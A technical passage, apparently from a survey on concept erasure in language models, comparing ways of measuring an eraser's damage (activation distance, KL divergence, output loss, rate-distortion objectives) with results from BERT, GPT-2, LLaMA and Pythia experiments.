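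The ranking can fail even in a simple case. Suppose half the data are recipes and half are legal texts, with men and women equally common in both and the same gap δ in both, but the model is nine times as sensitive to movement along δ in legal texts. An eraser with access to the labels could close the gap evenly, or it could move the recipes 1.8 times as far as needed and the legal texts only 0.2 times as far. Either way, the class averages over the whole dataset are equal, so gender is linearly guarded. The uneven eraser has a 64% larger mean squared distance than the even one, but a 64% smaller expected KL divergence.

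The drawback of this edit is that gender stays readable within each kind of text. An affine eraser usually couldn't make the edit, because it would have to treat gender differently in different kinds of text.

### Large edits, plateaus and boundaries

The formula for KL divergence leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the edit's length. *FishBack* derives a radius within which these terms are safely small, and tests larger edits in synthetic models where the exact answer can be computed. These edits were typically between 82 and 1,183 times the safe radius, but the direction with the lowest KL divergence according to the formula still had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the direction whose true KL divergence was lowest. The formula may therefore still rank directions accurately when edits are too large for it to give the right KL divergence.

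Trained language models are less smooth than that test suggests. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. When they started from an activation from real text, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They found no such plateau when they started from random activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

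In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) edited the residual stream, the running activation that each layer of a transformer adds to. Working with Qwen2 and OLMo models of up to 7 billion parameters, they moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's and measured how far the final activation moved. When the two prompts were dissimilar, the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. Between similar prompts, the final activation moved at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while in untrained models the final activation moved at a nearly constant rate.

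Doubling an edit may change little inside a stable region, while a small addition near a boundary can change the prediction. The dependence of G on h is most abrupt at these boundaries. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) measured Jacobians along a path across such a boundary in GPT-2 Large. The Jacobians of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, spiked in size at the boundary. Holding the MLPs' outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had little effect. The plateaus grew flatter with every layer between the edit and the measurement, so this effect is stronger for early edits than for late ones.

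Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended these findings to Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how much a block of layers stretched or compressed each part of a circle of equal-length activations. Activations from real text lay in compressed areas, or basins, where the layers pull nearby points together. On a circle through two such activations, a stretched region, or barrier, separated their basins. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones tended to share one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

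They also tested whether basins help determine how far to move an activation. To switch Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, they added the difference between the two languages' average activations. On text from outside the tuning data, the best single strength made a Chinese token the model's top choice 74.8% of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each input, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. An oracle that tried every strength reached 82.4%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that some activations need a larger edit than others to produce the same change.

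Basins could also mislead someone who erases a concept to find out whether a model uses it. If the edit leaves the activation on its plateau, the later layers may remove most of its effect on the output, even though a larger edit in the same direction would have changed the output. A small effect is then weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

### What sparse autoencoders show about distance

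A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original, so putting it back into the model is an edit the size of the reconstruction error. Standard SAE training keeps this error small, assuming, much as LEACE does, that smaller edits do less damage.

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in GPT-2 small with random edits of the same length. The SAE errors changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random edits did, measured by KL divergence. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that they also raised the cross-entropy loss more. It also reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector. The errors are thus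 systematic, and a systematic error can do more harm than random noise of equal length.

Much of Gurnee's gap came from the choice of noise. Gurnee's random edits were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison on about 2 million tokens with edits that reflected this variation. They generated random vectors with the covariance of real activations and used the difference between two of them as the direction of each edit. At layer 6, these edits had nearly the same effect as SAE errors of equal length, though the match was looser at some other layers.

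This makes the autoencoders look less strange, but distance is still a poor measure of damage, because random edits that followed the covariance of real activations changed the output more than other random edits of the same length. The result also bears on the random controls in erasure experiments. Deleting random directions may do little harm simply because the model is insensitive to them, even if the control matches the real erasure in size. A control that follows the covariance of the activations would be a stricter test.

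Lee and Heimersheim then stretched each edit at layer 6 from length 0 to 101. The average distance between two real activations there was 81.59. The mean KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly in a straight line.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of the activation. Their reconstructions are generally far from the original activation but change the output probabilities little, as measured by KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim extended edits in the direction of these reconstruction errors, the KL divergence stayed low until the edits reached a length of around 50, more than half the average distance between two real activations, and then rose sharply. For standard SAEs, the curve was close to that of the covariance-matched noise.

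An altered activation may lead to the same output through different computations in later layers, so a low KL divergence doesn't prove that the model is computing in its usual way. For this reason, one variant of end-to-end SAE also penalises errors in the activations of those layers.

Reversing the sign of an edit can change how much it affects the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison by Jack Lindsey in which deleting an SAE feature harmed the model's performance significantly more than doubling it. The two edits have the same length and opposite directions, so they have equal values under every norm and under the formula with G. Lee and Heimersheim found something similar for whole activations, where edits that subtracted part of the original had larger effects than edits that only added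 something else. Erasure often has to subtract something that the network produced, so random additions may be a poor guide to how much erasure harms performance.

### Which directions matter most

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested directions built the same way as δ, using matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated activations at an early layer towards each direction and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. For KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least.

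They also asked whether any quadratic norm could describe the pattern. In their model, the response depends on a sum of terms, one for each direction, each raised to the power p. If p is 2, a quadratic norm describes the response. If p is larger, an edit that mixes two concept directions must be longer to have the same effect than a quadratic norm predicts.

| Directions (Gemma-2-9B) | Mean fitted p |
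|---|---|
| Differences between concept averages | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The exponent for concept directions stayed above 2 in five other models, and regardless of whether the researchers measured the response by Euclidean distance, cosine distance or KL divergence. The median was about 2.3. At that value, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% longer than a quadratic norm predicts to have the same effect. If the same rule held for 100 directions, the mixture would have to be 35% longer. A quadratic norm is therefore a reasonable approximation of how a few directions combine, provided someone has measured how sensitive the model is to each. The 70-fold differences between directions are the larger problem for Euclidean distance.

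*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divided activation space by its relation to the token that the model is about to predict. Guda first set aside that token's unembedding direction. The second group contained the few directions along which the remaining activations varied most between prompts, and it had an effective dimension of about 4 in instruction-tuned models on questions with one-token answers. A third group had an effective dimension of about 10, and the rest of the space consisted of thousands of other directions. These two effective dimensions did not grow with model width across 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

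Disrupting the first few high-variance directions changed the generated text immediately and often changed what kind of task the model appeared to be doing. Disrupting the next group changed the text several tokens later and left the framing intact. The thousands of remaining directions line up only weakly with the next token, but generating text still required them. Edit size could explain part of the difference between the groups, because disrupting high-variance directions can move activations further.

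The delayed effects are a problem for G as well as for distance. *FishBack* defines G by the next-token prediction, so an edit can look very small under G and still disrupt the text a few tokens later. Measuring an eraser's effect on generated text therefore requires generating text with the edited model.

### How much of the plateau is an artefact

KL divergence itself can produce a curve that starts flat and then rises steeply. In the two-token example, everything before the softmax is linear, with no basins or boundaries. Yet for the confident prediction, the exact KL divergence rises from 0.007 to 0.042, 0.39 and 3.35 with each doubling of the edit's size, then grows almost linearly. Lee and Heimersheim's curves have the same shape. The shape of a KL curve is therefore poor evidence that the later layers are correcting an edit.

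Stronger evidence comes from measurements before the softmax. Janiak and colleagues found their jumps in the Euclidean distance between final-layer activations. Giglemiani and colleagues chose the same measure for GPT-2 small because plots of KL divergence tended to hide the plateaus. The measure also seems unlikely to produce the jumps by itself, since untrained models and similar prompts gave nearly straight lines.

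Layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, could also explain the unequal effects. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their test on a version of GPT-2 Large without it and got almost identical curves. However, that version began as a model with layer normalisation, so it might have kept behaviour that a model trained without it would not learn.

Some early results have held up less well. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that activations were more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than towards a random one. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same, with the steepest rise at a length of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random ones. But both experiments also subtracted the original activation as they moved away from it. When Lee and Heimersheim removed that component, they found almost no difference between real and covariance-matched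 directions. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the earlier finding, but the plateaus around real activations don't depend on it.

The cause of the plateaus is less clear. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest error correction that protects individual features, but say the plateaus could instead reflect general robustness from training. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model which behaves correctly on many slightly different inputs should have flat regions around them anyway. Under either explanation, edits that move an activation the same distance can have different effects. Janiak and colleagues noted that Gemma did not show the pattern they saw elsewhere, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

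### What distance can still rank

Distance predicts harm best when edits start from the same activation and move it in the same direction. The longer edit then usually does more harm. Lee and Heimersheim's average curves rise for every type of direction they tried, though the individual curves were less clear-cut. An engineer deciding how strongly to apply an edit can reasonably expect the weaker version to do less damage, but the difference will be small if both versions stay on the plateau.

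Distance is also a fair way to compare erasers that remove the same two-valued concept at the same layer by moving points along δ. They share a direction, so the large differences in sensitivity between directions mostly cancel. The comparison can still be wrong if one eraser concentrates its movement on the inputs where the model is most sensitive. LEACE's advantage over mean projection comes from this kind of comparison and is probably real in most cases, although no theorem guarantees it for a nonlinear network.

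The comparison is weaker when an eraser also deletes other directions, as INLP does, because the extra movement may have little effect on the model. Erasers that follow the natural variation of the activations, such as MANCE, could make a longer edit that does less harm.

Distances are hardly comparable across concepts or layers. Each concept has its own δ, and the model may be many times more sensitive to one than to another. Activations generally grow longer as they pass through a network, and G changes from layer to layer, so an edit of length 10 can be drastic in an early layer and trivial in a later one. Comparing edits across concepts or layers therefore requires running the edited activations through the rest of the model.

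## Measuring damage by the model's output loss

To measure damage by output loss, a researcher runs the frozen model twice on held-out text, which was not used to fit the eraser. The first run leaves the activations unchanged. In the second, the eraser edits them at a chosen layer, and the later layers compute from the edited values. The researcher then reports the rise in cross-entropy, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, or both. The researcher does not have to choose a norm to measure the edit, because the frozen layers turn it into a change in the predictions.

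### How loss and KL divergence differ

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It rises only when an edit makes the predictions worse. KL divergence doesn't depend on which word came next, so any change in the predictions raises it, including an improvement.

Suppose two words are equally likely to follow a phrase, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the effect of four edits, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

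| Probabilities after the edit | Change in expected cross-entropy | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.42 | 0.15 |

Swapping the probabilities produces the largest KL divergence but doesn't change the loss. If the original probabilities were correct, the expected rise in cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence for every edit. The two measures therefore differ most where the original model predicts badly.

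Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer KL divergence for studying how a model works. A model may give up some accuracy on one task to do better on others. Deleting the part responsible would then lower the cross-entropy loss on that task, which would look like an improvement even though the deletion removed something the model was using. KL divergence also needs less text for a stable estimate, because a text contains only one next word for each context, while the original model gives a probability for every possible next word. Cross-entropy is more relevant for an engineer who only wants good predictions.

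### Erasing part of speech from BERT

Elazar and colleagues measured word-prediction accuracy and KL divergence after using INLP to erase linguistic properties from BERT's last layer. In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered this to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction. This suggests that BERT's output layer doesn't use information about phrase boundaries.

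*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments and added two newer erasers. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
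|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 | 12.3 | 61.9 |
| As many random directions | 12.3 | 56.5 | 89.7 |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

The replication reached the opposite conclusion about fine part of speech. INLP deleted 585 directions for this property in the original study and 765 in the replication, some of them overlapping, in a space of 768 dimensions. Deleting that many random directions did more harm than the real erasure, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP's training. Mean projection and LEACE deleted at most 45 directions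 and did clearly more harm than their random controls on all three properties. The results come from a single run, but the gaps are large.

The three erasers also give different estimates of how much BERT relies on coarse part of speech. BERT's accuracy fell by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, although all three had brought a linear probe's accuracy close to or below that of always guessing the most common class. If the fall measured only BERT's reliance on linearly readable part of speech, the three numbers should have been similar, so most of INLP's effect must have come from something else.

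Restoring the erased dependency labels and retraining the output layer led to the same conclusion, with accuracy reaching 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after INLP. These results should be compared with a baseline above the original 94%, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar comparison at each of BERT's layers, using 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but the tags could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. They concluded from the LEACE results that BERT's reliance on part of speech is concentrated there.

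The move from layer 6 to layer 11 may be due as much to the control as to the eraser. Elazar and colleagues had already found the largest effect at layer 11 using INLP, but they plotted the difference between INLP and a random control that deleted the same number of directions. The random control in the later experiment deleted only 18 dimensions, too few to show the effect of deleting 360. Subtracting a matched control may remove much of the general damage that makes layer 6 stand out.

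### Erasing part of speech at every layer

A model can recover from an edit at a single layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers could still predict it, losing only 6 to 13 percentage points. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces, and the later layers can apparently make some of them linearly readable again.

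Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fitted the erasers in order because each edit changes the activations in later layers, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model might have missed part of the concept. They fitted the first layer's eraser, applied it, ran the edited activations through that layer and fitted the next eraser on the result.

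They tested the method on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure the loss. They also scrubbed the models with SAL and ran a control that deleted random subspaces of the same rank at every layer. The table gives the cross-entropy in bits per byte of text, so that models with different tokenisers can be compared. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

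| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

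Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute SAL's higher losses to collateral damage.

The same reasoning applies to LEACE. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than the unigram baseline. A model that had lost all context could still match that baseline by always outputting the overall token frequencies, so missing information alone can't explain a loss above the baseline's 2.66 bits per byte. The edited activations must have led these models to give low probabilities to the tokens that came next. For Pythia 6.9B, 0.91 of the 2.93 bits-per-byte increase in loss, or 31%, was above the baseline. The share was 21% for the 12B model and 7% for the 160M model. These are minimum figures for the harm from misleading activations, because such activations could also account for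 some of the increase below the baseline.

LEACE makes the smallest edit to the activations it receives at each layer, but earlier edits have already changed those activations. The theorem doesn't limit the combined effect of dozens of edits in a nonlinear network. Larger models have more layers and therefore receive more edits, which could explain why scrubbing raised the loss more for LLaMA 30B than for LLaMA 7B, though the larger model may also use part of speech more. In the Pythia models, the increase in loss is less consistently related to size.

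Scrubbing with LEACE doesn't always destroy other information. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used it to remove syntactic features from translation models. As a check, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the scrubbed activations to translate single content words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax. The classifier's performance fell only slightly. Because they trained it after the edit, the test shows that information about the words survived, but not that the frozen layers could still use it.

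### What a rise in loss can and can't identify

Collateral damage inflates a model's measured reliance on a concept, while incomplete erasure reduces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns of both problems in amnesic probing. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible number is weak evidence that the measurement is accurate.

If two erasers remove the same information about a concept but one raises the loss less, the extra loss from the other is avoidable. The smallest increase is therefore an upper limit on the legitimate loss, the part that no eraser could have prevented. In the scrubbing experiment, using LEACE instead of SAL lowers this limit by 0.6 to 1.5 bits per byte, depending on the model, and a better eraser might lower it further.

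Comparing erasers by loss is fair only if they remove the concept equally well, since an eraser that does nothing leaves the loss unchanged. Canby and colleagues found that INLP and RLACE preserved other properties well (high selectivity) but left much of the target concept in place (low completeness). Making the edits stronger eventually reduced selectivity. Loss comparisons should therefore also report leakage, preferably measured with both linear and nonlinear probes, because the model's later layers are nonlinear.

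### Why equal rank is a weak control

Random erasure barely changed the loss of most models in the scrubbing experiment, but those random edits were probably much smaller than the concept erasures. On average, k random directions in a d-dimensional space contain k/d of an activation's squared length. For 17 directions out of 4,096, that is 0.4%, and the directions that carry a concept usually contain far more.

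*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a single learned direction held between 1.6% and 4.8% of the total variance across five sets of representations, while random directions held between 0.05% and 0.26% on average. Deleting either kind of direction reduces the rank by one, but deleting the learned direction removes many times as much variance.

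The BERT replication shows a similar gap. In experiments where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported that the cosine between an activation and its edited version averaged 0.97 after deleting 41 random directions and 0.81 after using mean projection to delete 41 directions for dependency labels. For an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine is the share of squared length that survives, so the random edit removed roughly 6% of the squared length and mean projection roughly 34%. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.7% after the random edit and to 44.6% after mean projection. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing the concept from the effect of making a larger edit.

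*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this weakness in its own control. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of their chosen directions from that of deleting any directions the model uses heavily.

One remedy is to match the energy, or squared size, of the edits. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, by rescaling the random edit for each token to the same length as the real one. Removing the chosen axis had an effect of 15.2 percentage points on the paper's measure. The 20 random directions averaged −1.9 points and none came close to the real effect, so the size of the edit doesn't explain that result.

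Energy matching usually subtracts too much, because an activation's component along a random direction tends to be shorter than the required edit. If the real edit is seven times as long as that component, the matched edit leaves the component six times its original size with the opposite sign. Such an edit no longer deletes the component, and it may create activations the model has never produced. Choosing random directions that follow the covariance of real activations should reduce the mismatch, because activations vary more along them.

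The number of random draws matters too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared its ablations with 500 random ones, which allows a p-value as low as 0.002. With 20 random directions, the lowest value the same formula can give is 0.048. The control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used one random subspace for three training runs, so the repeats measure variation between training runs but not between random subspaces.

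Even a well-matched control shows only that the deleted directions matter more than others. Those directions may carry information besides the concept, as in the earlier example of a gender probe that also picks up profession. Restoring the labels or comparing erasers addresses that problem more directly.

### Deleted information and misleading input

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing part of a model's computation can raise its loss. Deletion means the later layers no longer have information they need. Spoofing means the replacement gives them wrong information, either by making one input look like another or by creating an incoherent combination of values.

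They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. If the component gives no information, a sensible classifier assigns each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of one bit. If the component instead has the value it would have for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both replacements remove the correct information about the input, but the second also gives the classifier false information.

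Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with a single constant for all inputs, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Gradient descent adjusts the constant, starting from the component's average value. The constant carries no information about the input, so the deletion is complete.

The best constant gives the lowest loss of any replacement that is independent of the input, whether that replacement is fixed, such as zero, or random, such as the component's value on an unrelated text. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any loss above that of the best constant is therefore due to spoofing.

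Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) and each MLP block separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from setting the component to zero, 18% of the loss from using its value on another prompt, and 33% of the loss from using its average. So most of the damage the usual methods measured came from spoofing.

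These experiments removed whole components, but the idea also suits concept erasure. The constant b in an affine eraser doesn't affect guardedness, so a researcher could keep LEACE's matrix and train b to minimise the KL divergence. On the training text, the optimal b would do no more damage than LEACE's b, which keeps the average activation unchanged. Any improvement would show how much of LEACE's measured damage came from a poor choice of b. SAL has no constant to preserve the average, which may be one reason for its higher losses in the scrubbing experiment.

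LEACE's choice of b would be optimal for squared error in the output if the later layers were linear. Li and Janson point out that replacing a component with its average depends on the same assumption, and that the average can be an arbitrarily bad replacement in a nonlinear network.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. If a component normally carries exact information about its input, there may be no constant value that has a neutral effect on the later layers. The trained constant may also activate a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it was. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, because many spare mechanisms would waste a model's capacity.

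Unfamiliar activations are hard to avoid entirely. The values of neurons in the same layer nearly determine one another, so changing almost any of them creates a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that this is a problem only if the later computation treats the new combination differently. Training the model with dropout, which randomly sets values to zero, would train it to treat zero as missing information. But it would also change the model under study and make it more likely to store the same information in several places.

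### Later layers that compensate

Damage can also look smaller than expected because other parts of the model offset it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads across ordinary training text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with the change in that logit after they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the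 head improved the prediction. Sometimes later components performed worse after the head was removed, which added to the damage.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final activation by its size. Removing a head's output often makes the activation smaller, so the division enlarges whatever else supports the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain 30% of self-repair. Erasers that make activations smaller could have the same effect.

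Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present before the edit. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then changed those neurons' values in steps, from normal to the value for the opposite answer. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded, and their contributions changed roughly linearly. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which opposed the verdict in the unedited model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, much less than the earlier estimate for a different setting.

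On this account, the loss after an edit correctly measures a component's net effect, including how much other parts of the model normally counteract it. A researcher who uses this loss to estimate the component's direct contribution will underestimate it. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the edited model, because users will also receive the compensated output.

Ahmad and colleagues also show why ablation methods can give different results. Setting a neuron to zero may weaken its signal on one prompt and reverse it on another, depending on where zero lies relative to the neuron's values on true and false statements. Part of a measured difference between two methods may therefore come from how far each one moved the signal.

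### Damage that an average hides

An average can hide severe damage to a model's predictions of particular kinds of words. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from BERT's representations, its overall accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57% to 33%, but the drop varied widely across kinds of words.

| Hidden word | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
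| Conjunction | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 16.6 |
| Particle | 96.4 | 18.7 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 34.3 |

After the edit, BERT often predicted a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that mean projection and LEACE also did most of their damage to grammatical words.

Conjunctions and determiners are common enough to affect the average loss, but abilities the model uses less often may not be. Suppose a model needs certain knowledge for one token in 10,000, and an edit raises the loss on each of those tokens by 10 bits. The model would then give the correct token about a thousandth of its former probability, yet the average loss would rise by only 0.001 bits per token. The concept-scrubbing results have only two decimal places, so they would not show a change that small. Averaging KL divergence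 over all tokens can hide this kind of damage just as easily.

Breaking the loss down by word class only reveals damage to the classes someone chose to examine. Reporting the tokens whose loss rose most avoids having to choose classes, though it still can't detect damage to an ability that the held-out text never requires. Rushing and Nanda similarly measured each head's self-repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest, because each head mattered on only a small share of tokens.

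## Rate–distortion objectives and the choice of distortion

Measuring output loss requires running the whole model on text. FaRM and KRaM, two nonlinear erasers, instead use a measure from rate–distortion theory that can be computed from the representations and the concept labels alone. Claude Shannon founded the theory to work out how far a signal can be compressed if the copy may differ from the original.

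### The fewest bits for a given error

Suppose a sender has to describe a long series of fair coin flips. An exact description takes one bit per flip. If the receiver tolerates errors, the sender can transmit half of the flips and let the receiver guess the rest, which uses half a bit per flip and gets 25% of all the flips wrong. A code that describes long blocks of flips together can lower the error to about 11% at the same rate, and no code can do better.

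The rate–distortion function R(D) gives this limit for any source:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂) over all replacements X̂ with average d(X, X̂) ≤ D.

Here X is the original value, I is mutual information in bits, and the distortion d measures how bad each replacement is. For the coin, d is 1 for a wrong flip and 0 for a right one, so R(0) = 1, R(0.11) ≈ 0.5 and R(0.5) = 0. For a Gaussian variable with variance σ² and squared-error distortion, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter.

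A compressor uses as few bits as it can for a given distortion, but an eraser should keep as much information about the original as it can once the concept is gone.

### Why the theory can't choose the distortion

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. A sender with one bit can transmit the sign of either coordinate, and the receiver sets the other coordinate to zero. Keeping the large coordinate gives a mean squared error of 1, and keeping the small one gives 100. But if a frozen reader uses only the small coordinate, keeping the large one destroys everything the reader needs, while keeping the small one preserves it. R(D) can be defined with either squared error or the reader's error as the distortion, and its definition gives no reason to prefer one.

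Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, say the main problem with rate–distortion theory is that the distortion measure determines which features of a signal matter, yet its choice "is not part of the theory". For example, a transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and loses nothing if you want the words, but it may lose everything you need to identify the speaker. Rate–distortion theory therefore can't justify measuring an eraser's damage by squared distance.

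**Logarithmic loss** scores a probability distribution instead of a single guess. The receiver assigns a probability q(x) to every possible original, and the loss is log₂(1/q(x)) for the true one. The average loss is lowest when q is the true distribution of X given X̂, and it then equals H(X|X̂), the remaining uncertainty about X. Limiting log loss therefore limits lost mutual information, and R(D) = H(X) − D. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (No and Weissman, 2017) points out that a very simple code achieves this rate by sending some of the values exactly and giving the overall frequencies for the rest. For the coin, sending half of the flips is therefore optimal under log loss, although it was far from optimal when the score was the share of wrong flips.

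No and Weissman also prove that every compression problem with fixed-length codes has an equivalent problem under log loss, with the same best codes. This doesn't make log loss the right measure of damage, because the receiver in the equivalent problem may use only distributions from a particular list, and working out that list requires the original distortion measure.

Squared error is a special case of log loss. If the receiver always assumes that the original lies in a round Gaussian cloud centred on X̂, the log loss is the squared distance, up to scale and a constant. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, rely on this when they train a network to compress personal data while hiding a sensitive attribute. Their decoder receives the attribute separately, so encoding the attribute again wastes bits, and compressing harder also removes it. In census-style records of 49,000 people, hiding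 gender more thoroughly first blurred working hours, then relationship status and occupation, and finally marital status. The round-cloud assumption fails badly for an edit that flips every sign, because the original is then on the opposite side of zero from X̂.

Tishby and colleagues proposed the **information bottleneck**, which replaces the distortion measure with a second variable Y that defines what is relevant. It minimises I(X; X̂) − βI(X̂; Y), where β sets the weight on information about Y. The KL divergence between the distributions of Y given X and Y given X̂ then emerges from the solution as the distortion measure. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) derives the same problem from log loss, for a sender who must describe Y but can observe only X.

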